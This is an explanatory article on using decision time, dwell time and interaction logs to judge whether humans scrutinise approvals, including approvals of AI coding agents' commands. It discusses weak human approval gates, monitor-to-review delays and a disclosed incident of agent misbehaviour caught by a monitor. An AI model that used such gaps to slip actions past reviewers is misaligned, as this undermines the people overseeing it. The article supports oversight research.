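# Decision time, dwell time and interaction logs as measures of reviewer scrutiny

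## What scrutiny means and how a trace can count as evidence of it

Decision time, dwell time and interaction logs are indirect measures of whether a person examined something before approving it. They are needed wherever work has to pass a human check, for example when an engineer accepts a colleague's code change, a doctor dismisses a drug warning and signs the prescription, or a developer lets an AI agent run a command. The software records the decision but usually very little about how the person reached it, so researchers and managers use by-products of the work, such as how many seconds passed or which files the reviewer opened.

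AI coding agents, programs that write code and run commands on a developer's behalf, provide a simple case. Partway through a task the agent stops and asks to run `python3 setup.py`. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give this command as an example of a request that looks routine, although approving it runs whatever code the script happens to contain. One developer opens the script, reads it and clicks "Yes". Another is halfway through an email and clicks "Yes". In Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, either click would leave an entry much like this one (the values are invented):

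`claude_code.tool_decision   2026-12-01T10:14:09Z   tool_name=Bash   decision=accept   source=user_temporary`

According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, the last field distinguishes a person's click from an automatic approval by a saved rule. The log includes the command's text only if an administrator has turned on another setting. No field records whether the person read anything. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to the logs of a second agent product called Claude Cowork, lists the same core fields. Claude Code also has an optional tracing feature, in beta and off by default, that records the time spent waiting for the decision. That time might distinguish the two developers, but it may not if the second one finished the email before clicking.

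Developers like the second one are not rare. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said that they often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%. Only 20% reported logging or auditing agent actions at all. These figures are based on developers' own accounts of their habits.

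### A definition by effect

From here on, scrutiny means examination that makes the verdict depend on the item, so that the reviewer would probably have refused a bad one. The test is whether the reviewer would still have clicked to approve if the harmless `setup.py` had been replaced with one that copies the developer's passwords to a stranger, and everything else had stayed the same.

This definition classifies some cases differently from one based on effort. A developer who glances at a command that only lists a folder, and approves it within a second, may have scrutinised it well, provided that they would not have approved a command to delete the folder. Someone can study a request to run a script for a minute and still give it no scrutiny in this sense, because the prompt does not show what the script does. A reviewer who refuses everything also gives no scrutiny, since their verdict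 does not depend on the item.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of human oversight of AI in general in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they say that detecting errors depends partly on whether the errors are detectable. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also argues for measuring detection and the quality of interventions, rather than just checking that an approval button exists.

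This section defines scrutiny by its effect because that effect is the purpose of the approval. A definition based on completing certain steps would be far easier for an auditor to check, but a reviewer can complete every step and still pass the malicious script. However, nobody can directly observe scrutiny defined by its effect in a single past approval, because the log doesn't record what the developer would have done with a different script.

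### Misses, false alarms and prevalence

Scrutiny can be measured over many items, using two error rates. The miss rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer rejects. Neither rate means much alone, since a reviewer can bring misses down to zero by rejecting everything. The sign of scrutiny is how much more often the reviewer rejects faulty items than sound ones.

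Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of accept-or-reject judgements, separates sensitivity from the criterion. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which language models play the reviewer, describes sensitivity as how well the reviewer tells flawed work from sound work, and the criterion as how much evidence of a problem the reviewer requires before rejecting. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can have quite different rejection rates if one requires more evidence than the other.

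A third quantity belongs to the items and not to the reviewer. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a fault.

In one arm of the experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 participants without a software background approved or denied each of 18 actions by an AI agent in a simulated day. All participants had the same scripted goals. Eleven of the actions were necessary for those goals, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The prevalence of excessive actions was therefore 39%, which is very high. Participants blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions, a miss rate of about 40%, and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Their verdicts therefore depended on the action, though far from completely. Some of the misses may have been preferences.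 Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people might welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

The figure that every log does contain is the share of requests approved. With prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, it is

approval rate = (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) + *p* × *m*

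The miss rate is what one wants to know, but it is multiplied by *p*, the share of requests that are bad, so it barely affects the approval rate when *p* is small. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad. A careful reviewer catches nine of them and wrongly refuses about 10 of the 990 good ones, for an approval rate of 98.1%. A reviewer who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. A third reviewer, who also reads nothing but refuses a random 3% of requests, has a rate of 97% and so looks stricter than the careful one.

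The same reviewers can also produce very different rates on different material. Yan's participants approved about 73% of everything put before them. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 1%, they would have approved about 94%. (The error rates would probably not stay the same, because people who seldom meet a fault tend to miss more of them.)

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts, and treats this high rate as a sign that many people click by reflex. It also says that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, attentive users would approve about as many. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which may suggest that they pay more attention to plans. But a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the difference could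 instead come from how often there is something to reject. A long run of approvals is no better as evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Researchers can settle whether reviewers scrutinize what they approve by planting a fault and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The result calls for some caution because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic published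 it in support of replacing manual approval with an automated check. Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate for the same testers, so some of the 143 may have been people who refuse prompts now and then, in which case even fewer than 13.6% noticed the danger. Developers guarding their own work might well do better, but they would have to do far better before one could call the typical approval a check.

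*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes that banks routinely run tests of this kind, in which they inject wrong but harmless proposals, intercept them before they take effect, and count how many the reviewers catch. Under its draft scheme, an agent whose approval logs show reflexive acceptance would count as more autonomous than its settings imply. The supporting evidence includes approval time, edit rate and rejection rate. The rejection rate has the weakness just described without an independent estimate of how many proposals were bad.

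### Three families of trace

Planted faults give a catch rate for a group of reviewers, or for one reviewer over some months, but they don't show whether the developer who approved a change at 10:14 read `setup.py`. Answering that requires a trace recorded with every approval, and three kinds are available: decision time, dwell time and interaction logs.

Time is the easiest trace to collect, because it requires only a record of when the request appeared and when the decision came. Interaction traces are logged events in the review software, such as opening a file, scrolling or moving the cursor. Gaze traces come from an eye tracker, which records where the eyes pause and for how long. They are the most direct record of reading, but most workplaces do not have them. They can reveal things that reviewers do not report. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which developers did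 not review code more thoroughly overall when it was labelled as AI-written, but their eyes rested on it for longer. In the same study, what reviewers said they intended differed from what they did.

Decision time, dwell time and interaction logs are proxies for scrutiny, which is harder to measure. A proxy's value as evidence depends on how often the trace appears when the reviewer scrutinized the work and how often it appears when the reviewer did not. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, uses these two frequencies to update the probability that scrutiny took place.

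Suppose that half of all approvals are real reviews, in the sense that the reviewer gave the item scrutiny, and half are empty. Suppose also that the reviewer opened the file in 98% of the real reviews and in 60% of the empty ones, since people open files out of habit or because the software puts a link in the way. These numbers are invented. For 1,000 approvals they give:

| | Opened the file | Did not open it | Total |
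|---|---|---|---|
| Real review | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Empty approval | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| All approvals | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

If the log shows that the reviewer opened the file, the probability that the review was real rises only from 50% to 62% (490/790). If the log shows that the reviewer did not open it, the probability falls to about 5% (10/210), so a missing event is much stronger evidence than a recorded one.

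We update the odds that a review was real by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is the frequency of the observation in real reviews divided by its frequency in empty ones. The ratio is 0.98/0.60, or about 1.6, for "opened" and 0.02/0.40, or 1/20, for "not opened". Opening the file is almost necessary for a real review but far from sufficient.

Further traces of the same sort add less evidence when they tend to occur together. Three independent traces, each with a ratio of 1.6, would raise the probability from 50% to about 81%. But a person who opens a file as a formality may well scroll through it as a formality too. If the three traces always occur together, the probability rises only to 62%, the same as with one trace.

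This asymmetry depends on the numbers assumed. If many careful reviewers read the file in a separate editor that the log does not cover, so that only 70% of real reviews contain the event, its absence lowers the probability only from 50% to 43%. If the event rarely happened without reading, so that it appeared in only 5% of empty approvals, its presence would raise the probability to 95%. The starting probability also matters. If nine in 10 of a reviewer's approvals are real, an unopened file still leaves a 31% chance that this one was real, which is weak grounds for an accusation.

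To judge whether a trace such as a duration, a scroll or an eye fixation is evidence of scrutiny, we need to know how often it occurs among reviewers who would have caught a fault and how often among those who would have let it through. With both rates, we can tell whether the trace is like the opened file in the example, whose absence can show that an approval involved no scrutiny but whose presence can't show that the reviewer examined the work.

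## What the clock records: waiting, idling and reviewing

Time-to-approve is the time from when a request is sent, or appears on screen, until someone approves it. Much of what happens in that time is not reviewing. The table follows an invented pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it joins the main code.

| Time | Event | In an ordinary log? |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | An AI agent opens the pull request | Yes |
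| 09:01 | The software emails the reviewer | Sometimes |
| 11:30 | The reviewer opens the page and starts reading | Only if the software logs page views |
| 11:38 | The reviewer goes to lunch and leaves the page open | No |
| 12:20 | The reviewer comes back and reads the rest | No |
| 12:26 | The reviewer clicks "Approve" | Yes |

The time-to-approve is 206 minutes. The request waited unread for 150 of them, lunch took 42, and the reviewer worked on the change for the other 14. Those 14 minutes are the active review time, the only part in which the reviewer was examining anything. In general:

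time-to-approve = waiting + interruptions + active review time

An ordinary log records the total time but not how it divides into waiting, idling and reviewing. If the reviewer had opened the page at 12:26 and approved the change at once, the total would still have been 206 minutes.

A permission prompt from a coding agent usually goes unanswered for less time, because it appears in a window the developer already has open. But the developer may have switched to something else while the agent worked, in which case most of the recorded interval is again time the developer spent away from the prompt.

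The clock can also start too late. Wu and colleagues report that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. Some of them may have read the relevant code before the prompt appeared, so a two-second approval could follow several minutes of reading. Others may just be counting on being able to interrupt later. An analyst can't tell the two groups apart by the length of the interval.

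### Estimating active review time

Estimating active review time more accurately requires logging more events than the request and the click. Meta, for instance, measures how long its engineers spend looking at code under review. Analysts commonly correct the raw interval in a few ways, but most of these corrections are biased against some kind of careful reviewer.

Starting the clock when the reviewer first opens the item excludes the time it sat unread. In the example, this cuts the measured time from 206 minutes to 56. It works less well when reviewers open a change to check its size and return to it the next day, because the whole night then counts as review. It also misses reading done elsewhere. Someone who studied the change for half an hour in their own editor and opened the review page only to approve it would look like someone who never read it.

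The software can instead count only the time when the review window has focus, meaning that it receives the reviewer's typing and clicks. This excludes time spent on email. But reviewers also use other windows to run the code or look up functions in the documentation, so the measure misses some of the most thorough reviewing. It may also count time when the reviewer is away from the desk, because the window can keep its focus.

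An idle cut-off deals with the empty desk. The software logs every scroll, click and keystroke, and the analyst discards any gap between two events that is longer than a set limit. Suppose that a reviewer's events leave gaps of 20, 30, 240, 20, 1,200 and 30 seconds. During the 240 seconds the reviewer was reading a difficult function that fitted on one screen, and during the 1,200 seconds they were on the phone. The true active review time is 340 seconds. The estimates are:

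| Idle cut-off | Estimated active review time |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 100 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 340 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 1,540 seconds |

The five-minute limit works here only because the phone call lasted longer than five minutes and the reading did not. If the call had lasted three minutes and the reading six, no limit would have kept the reading and discarded the call. A short limit penalises people who read without touching the mouse and favours people who scroll constantly, whether or not they read. Counting only the first minute of each long gap reduces this bias but adds a minute for every interruption. Because the choice of limit can matter so much, a result is more convincing if it holds under several limits.

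The median, the middle value over many items, needs no extra logging, and a few requests left over a weekend hardly change it. But if most requests wait longer than they take to review, the median still mostly measures waiting time. It can also hide a habit of deciding some requests very quickly. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each of 60 requests and two seconds on each of 40 others has a median of five minutes.

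An analyst can't find the median review time by subtracting the median wait from the median total time. Suppose three requests waited 1, 10 and 100 minutes and then took 30, 5 and 1 minutes to review. The median total is 31 minutes and the median wait is 10, a difference of 21 minutes, but the median review time is 5 minutes.

Analysts often drop extreme values. Dropping the longest times removes overnight waits, but also any difficult change that took a reviewer all afternoon. Dropping the shortest times as presumed misclicks or logging faults may remove the approvals made without any reading.

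### More approvals and longer waits

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, worked with only the two outer timestamps. They asked whether people become less careful about AI agents' code as they review more of it. They studied agents' pull requests to public projects on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. Their sample was the 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 of these pull requests, with 11,429 reviews in all over about seven months of 2025. They compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half.

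The share of reviews that approved the change rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Most of the others were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. Median latency, which the study measures from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review, rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues also divided the reviews into deciles by how far along they came in the reviewer's own history. Between the first decile and the tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Inline comments, or notes attached to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

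The paper offers three readings. In the first, trust calibration, reviewers have seen many sound changes and reasonably ask for less evidence about the next. In the second, deliberation under workload, a growing backlog slows reviews, but they still end in approval. In the third, reflexive habituation, reviewers look less closely after repeated good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, and suggest that changes spend longer in the queue while reviewers spend less time inspecting them.

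They did not measure inspection time, and the latency figures fit all three readings. A typical review might take 234 minutes early on and 810 minutes later, matching the two medians. If the reviewer spent 20 minutes on the early change and 10 on the late one, the wait grew by 586 minutes. If they spent 20 minutes and then 40, it grew by 556. The latency is the same whether inspection time halved or doubled, and the waits differ only slightly and were not recorded. The paper notes that reviewers may have built up a backlog or put off routine changes, or that agents may have begun submitting work at different times. Latency and approval were also almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.08, which could easily be chance).

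The paper acknowledges a rival explanation, that the code may have improved. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. If later changes contained fewer faults, careful reviewers would have approved more of them. Latency does not show whether the code improved either, because a reviewer might leave a change for 13 hours whether it was good or bad.

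Yu and colleagues fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers to see whether approvals followed the reviewer's experience or the calendar date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with date for only 46%. If approvals rose because the code improved, they should follow the date, so this result favours a change in the reviewers. But experience and date rise together for any one person, and half of the 400 reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, which is not much data for separating the two.

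The comparison with human-written code is less helpful. In the same projects, the approval rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. These opposite trends make a general softening of standards unlikely, but they are also what one would expect if the agents had improved.

The paper relies most on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more (a correlation of −0.56), and Yu and colleagues argue that people who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as deeply. I give this less weight than they do, since reviewers write comments when they find something to fix, and better code gives them less to write about. Part of the correlation probably also arises because an approval tends to need fewer comments than a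 review made up of comments, so a reviewer who shifts towards approvals will write less even if they read just as carefully.

Second looks could also explain some of the pattern. A person's first review in the data is almost certainly a first look at a change, but later reviews can include second looks at changes the agent has since corrected. Second looks would probably end in approval more often and need fewer comments. They would also have longer latencies, because latency is still measured from when the change was first opened. The paper does not discuss second looks or report how many there were, so it is hard to say how much they matter.

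Habituation may still be the explanation. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers refused the dangerous command less often after many earlier prompts, and an improvement in the agent's code could not have caused that. For Yu's reviewers, the most useful extra evidence would be the number of faults later found in the code they approved.

### What coding agents log about approvals

Coding agents can now export fairly detailed records of approvals, but timing is one of the weaker parts of those records. Claude Code's optional tracing records the wait for a user's decision as `claude_code.tool.blocked_on_user`, a single duration that combines time spent reading with time spent away. According to Anthropic, the duration of the whole tool call includes both this wait and the time the command takes to run, so someone who treats it as machine time could mistake a developer's absence for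 slow software. Claude Code also has a counter of active time that excludes idle periods, but it is not tied to individual approvals, and Anthropic's guide does not state the idle cut-off.

An analyst could also easily mistake automatic approvals for human approvals made in almost no time. In an ordinary interactive session, the label `user_temporary` marks a choice that a person made at a prompt. In sessions run through Anthropic's developer kit, later actions that match an earlier choice carry the same label, although nobody was asked again. The same rule applies to Claude Cowork, but newer versions of its desktop app also send the permission mode and the verdict of an automatic classifier, which should help identify decisions that no person made.

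OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has similar records but without the time spent waiting for approval. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, as of May 2026, describes an event that records whether a request was approved and whether the decision came from the user or a saved setting. It lists durations for many other things, including model requests and tool runs, but none for the approval. Codex can also limit its notifications to times when the terminal window is out of focus, so it has some information about whether the developer is looking at the terminal, but the guide does not list this among the logged fields.

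OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* recommends exporting approval decisions and other agent events because defenders using traditional security logs have to work out what the user intended. An approval is rather weak evidence of intent if the user didn't read the request.

Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* describes the logs of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in the VS Code editor. The logs record whether the user accepted an agent's edits, both for each file and for each block of changed lines. Copilot then measures how much of the accepted code survives over time. Survival may be more informative than a duration such as decision time, since code that the developer soon rewrites may have been accepted without much scrutiny. But developers also rewrite code for other reasons.

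Employers can increasingly require such records. According to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed OpenTelemetry export for VS Code and CLI* (2026), a company's settings for Copilot logging override the developer's own and determine whether the logs include the text of prompts and responses. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams keep logs of agent actions and review them with the resulting code, which would at least let reviewers see an approval alongside its consequences.

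### Latency in proposals for oversight

The 2026 draft scheme for banks by Hsu and colleagues uses latency as part of the evidence that human approval works. Latency matters for agents in tier T2, where a person approves every material action. If that approval is reflexive, the agent moves to T3, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when they are unsure.

The draft calls for the distribution of approval times, which is better than an average because it would show the reviewer with 40 two-second approvals. But it sets no minimum time and does not specify whether the clock starts when the agent sends the request or when the reviewer sees it. If it starts at sending, a bank whose staff leave requests unread for an hour will look more careful than one whose staff open them promptly and read them for two minutes. The draft is more precise about T3, where it separates the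 time until a person acknowledges a call for help from the time until they have competent control. Separating the time before a reviewer opens a request from the time spent reviewing it would similarly improve the evidence for T2.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concerns AI agents that do research inside AI companies while automated monitors check for misbehaviour. An agent can go on acting until a person steps in, so a long delay is dangerous however carefully that person eventually reads. The report proposes measuring this delay as "time-to-review-and-patch", the sum of three lags: from the agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy.

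In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. The total alone, about 2 hours and 48 minutes, would suggest that nobody was paying attention. The breakdown shows that a person responded quickly to the flag and that nearly all of the delay came afterwards, but it doesn't show how much of the 2.5 hours was spent investigating.

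Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to treat a lengthening delay during a surge of flags as a sign that the review team is overloaded. The expected wait is roughly the backlog divided by the rate at which people clear it. They imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review about 50 records of agent activity a week, as Anthropic's do. Clearing the flags would take 100 weeks. The example assumes that people would have to read every flagged record, but Anthropic's monitors now flag about 100,000 records in an ordinary week, and automated filtering leaves about 50 for people.

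Latency becomes a less reliable sign of overload as pressure grows, because a team can shorten its delays not only by hiring people but also by clicking through flags without reading them or letting AI agents resolve them. Pistillo and colleagues ask companies to report flags resolved by agents separately. They also propose testing whether human reviewers still notice flaws by planting some and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. No company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

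## Opened, scrolled, clicked: what interaction traces predict

Besides the time of a decision, review software can record which files the reviewer opened, which lines were on screen, where the cursor went and what the reviewer typed. Traces that take almost no effort to leave, such as opening a file, are most informative when they are missing. The presence of a trace that takes more effort, such as a written comment, is better evidence of scrutiny, but many careful reviewers leave none.

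### From opening a file to commenting on it

An "opened" event for the whole item is the weakest trace because it shows only that the reviewer displayed the item. Logging each file separately is more useful for large changes. If a change has ten files and the reviewer expanded three, they probably skipped the other seven. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, suggest that review tools show an indicator for each file that someone has opened, marked as reviewed or commented on. However, a reviewer who expanded all ten files may have read only the top of each. A missing event doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped a file, either. According to *Breaking the Alphabet* (2026), some code reviewers dislike the alphabetical order in which tools list files and use external tools to rearrange them, so the log may miss some of their reading.

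The next measure is the share of the content that entered the visible window. The software works out which lines are on screen from the scroll position, the height of the window and the layout of the page. Whenever that range changes, it starts a new interval, and it credits the length of each interval to every line in the range:

visible time of a line = total length of the intervals in which that line was on screen

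Suppose a reviewer approves a 400-line change after two minutes, in a window that shows 40 lines at a time. The log (invented) contains four intervals:

| Lines on screen | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | 50 |
| 41–80 | 30 |
| 81–120 | 20 |
| 1–40 again | 20 |

Only the first 120 of the 400 lines were ever on screen, so coverage is 30%. If the change contains one fault that is equally likely to be on any line, a reviewer who notices everything they see will still miss it 70% of the time, unless they read the rest elsewhere or something in those lines gives it away.

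High coverage is much weaker evidence. The same reviewer could have raised coverage to 100% by dragging the scroll bar through the remaining 280 lines in two seconds, with most of those lines on screen for about 0.3 seconds. Requiring a minimum time per line excludes such cases, but the analyst has to choose the minimum.

Time on screen is also hard to interpret because many lines are visible at once. Lines 1–40 were visible for 70 seconds. If the reviewer divided their attention evenly, each of those lines got 1.75 seconds, and each of lines 81–120 got half a second. A smaller window reduces this uncertainty. *TurkEyes* (2020), a set of tools for collecting attention data online, includes one that shows people an image on a phone and records which parts they zoom in on. Scrolling can be quite informative even on a full-sized screen. *User See, User Point* (Huang, White and Buscher, 2012)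 cites an earlier study of web search in which scrolling, combined with what was on screen, could work as well as eye tracking for expanding people's queries.

### Time on screen and faults found

*First Come First Served* (2022) compared how long files were visible on screen with whether reviewers found the defects planted in them. In its experiment, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change of five short Java files. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the positions of those two files for about half of the participants. The software recorded whether each file was fully on screen, partly on screen or out of view.

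The first file was on screen for 8.58 minutes on average and the last for 6.09. One of the two defects was a discount rule that left out a membership level named in its documentation. When it was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other was a missing `break` statement, which 26 of 50 people (52%) found in the first file and 24 of 56 (43%) in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper suggests that reviewers can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, but have to compare the code with the documentation to find the discount error.

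Reviewers, then, found one defect more often when it was in the file position that got more time on screen. This only indirectly supports visible time as a measure of scrutiny, because the experiment varied the order of the files, not the time, and its statistical models did not include how long each person had the faulty file on screen. The models did include the total length of the review, which did not predict detection of either defect, although the researchers had already excluded people who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes. The first file was typically on screen for more than eight minutes, yet 22 of 56 people missed the discount error in it.

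### The cursor as a stand-in for gaze

Cursor movement shows that someone was at the computer, which time on screen does not. Analysts would also like to use it to tell which part of the screen the person was reading, since recording it doesn't require an eye tracker. Most of the evidence for this comes from web search.

Huang and colleagues tracked the eyes and cursors of 36 people over 32 search tasks. The cursor trailed the eyes by 0.7 seconds on average. Some people kept it within about 130 pixels of where they were looking, while others averaged about 280, and these personal habits affected the distance more than the task did. The distance was smaller when people used the cursor to help them read and larger when they left it idle. A log of cursor positions will therefore tend to make people who read without touching the mouse look inattentive.

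Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, found a looser connection between eye and cursor. As their 47 participants looked through 2,776 pages of shopping results, the two were an average of 373 pixels apart. This distance is more than a third of the height of the screen they used, and slightly more than twice the 178 pixels reported in a 2011 study.

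Latifzadeh and colleagues trained models to predict from cursor movements whether an advertisement had received more than the median share of a person's gaze. The best F1 scores were 93% for text ads placed among the ordinary results and 73% for display ads with pictures. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right with the share of attended ads that it identified. The models were also given the position and size of each ad, so some of the accuracy may have come from the page layout rather than the cursor.

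Results from shopping may not apply to approvals. Latifzadeh and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which people judged whether web documents were relevant, a task closer to reviewing. On simple tasks, their mouse movements did not indicate attention. Attention also doesn't make a decision correct. In *Through Their Eyes* (2026), people chose films from a screen, and in more than 90% of sessions the film they clicked was among the two with the longest gaze and cursor time. A similar log might predict which of two proposals a reviewer will accept, without showing whether they accepted the right one.

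### Searches, links, comments and edits

Following a link or running a search is better evidence of scrutiny, because it shows the reviewer looked for information beyond the item itself. If the work needs outside information, doing neither can suggest a lack of scrutiny. *Leveraging Clickstream Trajectories to Reveal Low-Quality Workers in Crowdsourced Forecasting Platforms* (2020) grouped forecasters by the pages they visited before making a geopolitical forecast. One group tended to copy the consensus forecast exactly, and viewing only the ratings and the consensus chart was a sign of this.

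People often check things outside the tool they are using. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States, and many reported comparing AI output with other online resources. If a reviewer did this in another browser, the review tool's log would show only a pause.

Comments and edits take the most effort, and a comment that correctly describes a fault is nearly conclusive evidence that the reviewer examined that part of the item. The number of comments is much less useful. Rahman and colleagues compared comments with later bug fixes across 330,343 pull requests. After they allowed for the size of the change, files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of having received a comment than other files. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult files, which also break more often, so this doesn't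 mean that comments do harm. The measure of bugs is also rather crude. A file counted as faulty if the next pull request to change it did so in a commit whose message contained a word such as "fix" or "error", and 57% of the files met this standard.

A file may have no comments because it is correct, because the reviewer read it without writing anything, or because the reviewer overlooked it. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, possibly because reviewers paid less attention to each file or saved their comments for the files that matter.

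Two 2026 studies of people reviewing AI output show further problems with counting edits. In *EduPanel*, experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones, so their judgements depended partly on whether the AI was right. Yet they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). A log that counted only revisions would have missed most of this checking.

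*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) describes a tool that shows reviewers of AI-made video ads the problems AI judges have already flagged. Reviewers can accept a flag with one click, which copies the judge's label for the kind of problem onto their own mark. They kept that label on 91% of the marks made this way. The labels may often have been right, but a mark that looks like a specific human finding could have taken only one click.

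### Predicting quality from the whole log

Since no single trace is very reliable, researchers have tried combining them. In the best-known early attempt, *Instrumenting the Crowd* (2011), Rzeszotarski and Kittur studied workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They logged clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movement and switches to other windows. From these they calculated features such as the total distance scrolled, the delay before typing and the gap between the task time Amazon reported and the time they had logged. They then trained models to predict the quality of the work in three tasks from these features alone.

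In the easiest task, workers ticked the nouns in a list of 40 words. A submission passed if it classified at least 80% of the words correctly. A decision tree, a model that sorts cases with a series of simple questions, correctly predicted whether a submission passed or failed for 83.2% of the 185 submissions. Part of that accuracy is close to circular, because workers did the task by clicking, and one who clicked nothing could not have marked any nouns. Without the click counts, a tree based on scrolling, mouse movement and the time gap was still right 78.3% of the time.

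In another task, workers wrote keywords for images. Two raters judged 17 of the 114 submissions to be cheating, and a model using only the number of different characters typed and the total time identified cheating with 93.0% accuracy. In the third task, workers read a passage and answered nine questions about it. The model's predictions correlated at only 0.26 with the number of correct answers, so the traces accounted for about 7% of the variation in scores. This task is probably the closest of the three to reviewing, since the worker has to understand a text, and most of that work produces no keyboard or mouse activity.

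Rzeszotarski and Kittur's model carried over surprisingly well to a new task. When they trained it on the reading task and applied it to the noun task, its predictions correlated at 0.49 with the workers' scores, compared with 0.33 for a model trained on the noun task itself. This may be because many workers on the noun task made almost no effort, and any rough measure of activity would pick them out.

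Later work was less encouraging. Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues, in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability* (2018), collected 3,984 judgements from 106 Mechanical Turk workers on whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, and compared them with experts' answers. A decision tree similar to the 2011 one did worse than guessing that every judgement was right. Their best model for workers outside its training data used the order of events, such as a click followed by a scroll, and reached 68.8%.

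Accuracy means little without a baseline, the score a model could get by always guessing the more common outcome. The baselines for the first three rows below are calculated from the 2011 paper's counts.

| Task | Always guessing the common outcome | Model using traces |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns, pass or fail | 62.7% | 83.2% |
| Nouns, without click counts | 62.7% | 78.3% |
| Image keywords, cheating or not | 85.1% | 93.0% |
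| Relevance of web pages, new workers | 65.6% | 68.8% |

On the relevance task, predictions from the traces made only about a tenth fewer errors than the constant guess, but they still helped in combining judgements. When several workers had judged the same page, Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to the judgements that the model rated as reliable. At the best setting, the combined answers were 72.0% accurate, compared with 64.9% for a simple majority vote. A weak signal can improve an average over many judgements but still be far too weak to establish whether one person did their job on one occasion.

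### Validating a model on known answers

To validate a model of this kind for approvals, researchers mix items with known answers into the ordinary work, log the traces and check whether the traces distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones. Some of these items need to contain planted faults, because when bad requests are rare, someone who approves everything is nearly always right, and a model trained to predict correct verdicts could learn to rate approvals made without reading as sound. The useful comparison is between reviews that caught a planted fault and those that missed one.

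In an invented example, reviewers meet 200 planted faults, catching 120 and missing 80. Coverage was high, meaning at least 80% of the change appeared on screen, in 108 of the catches (90%) and 48 of the misses (60%). The probability of a catch is then 69% (108/156) with high coverage and 27% (12/44) with low coverage, compared with 60% overall. The same calculation with real data would give an organisation the two rates it needs to interpret its own logs.

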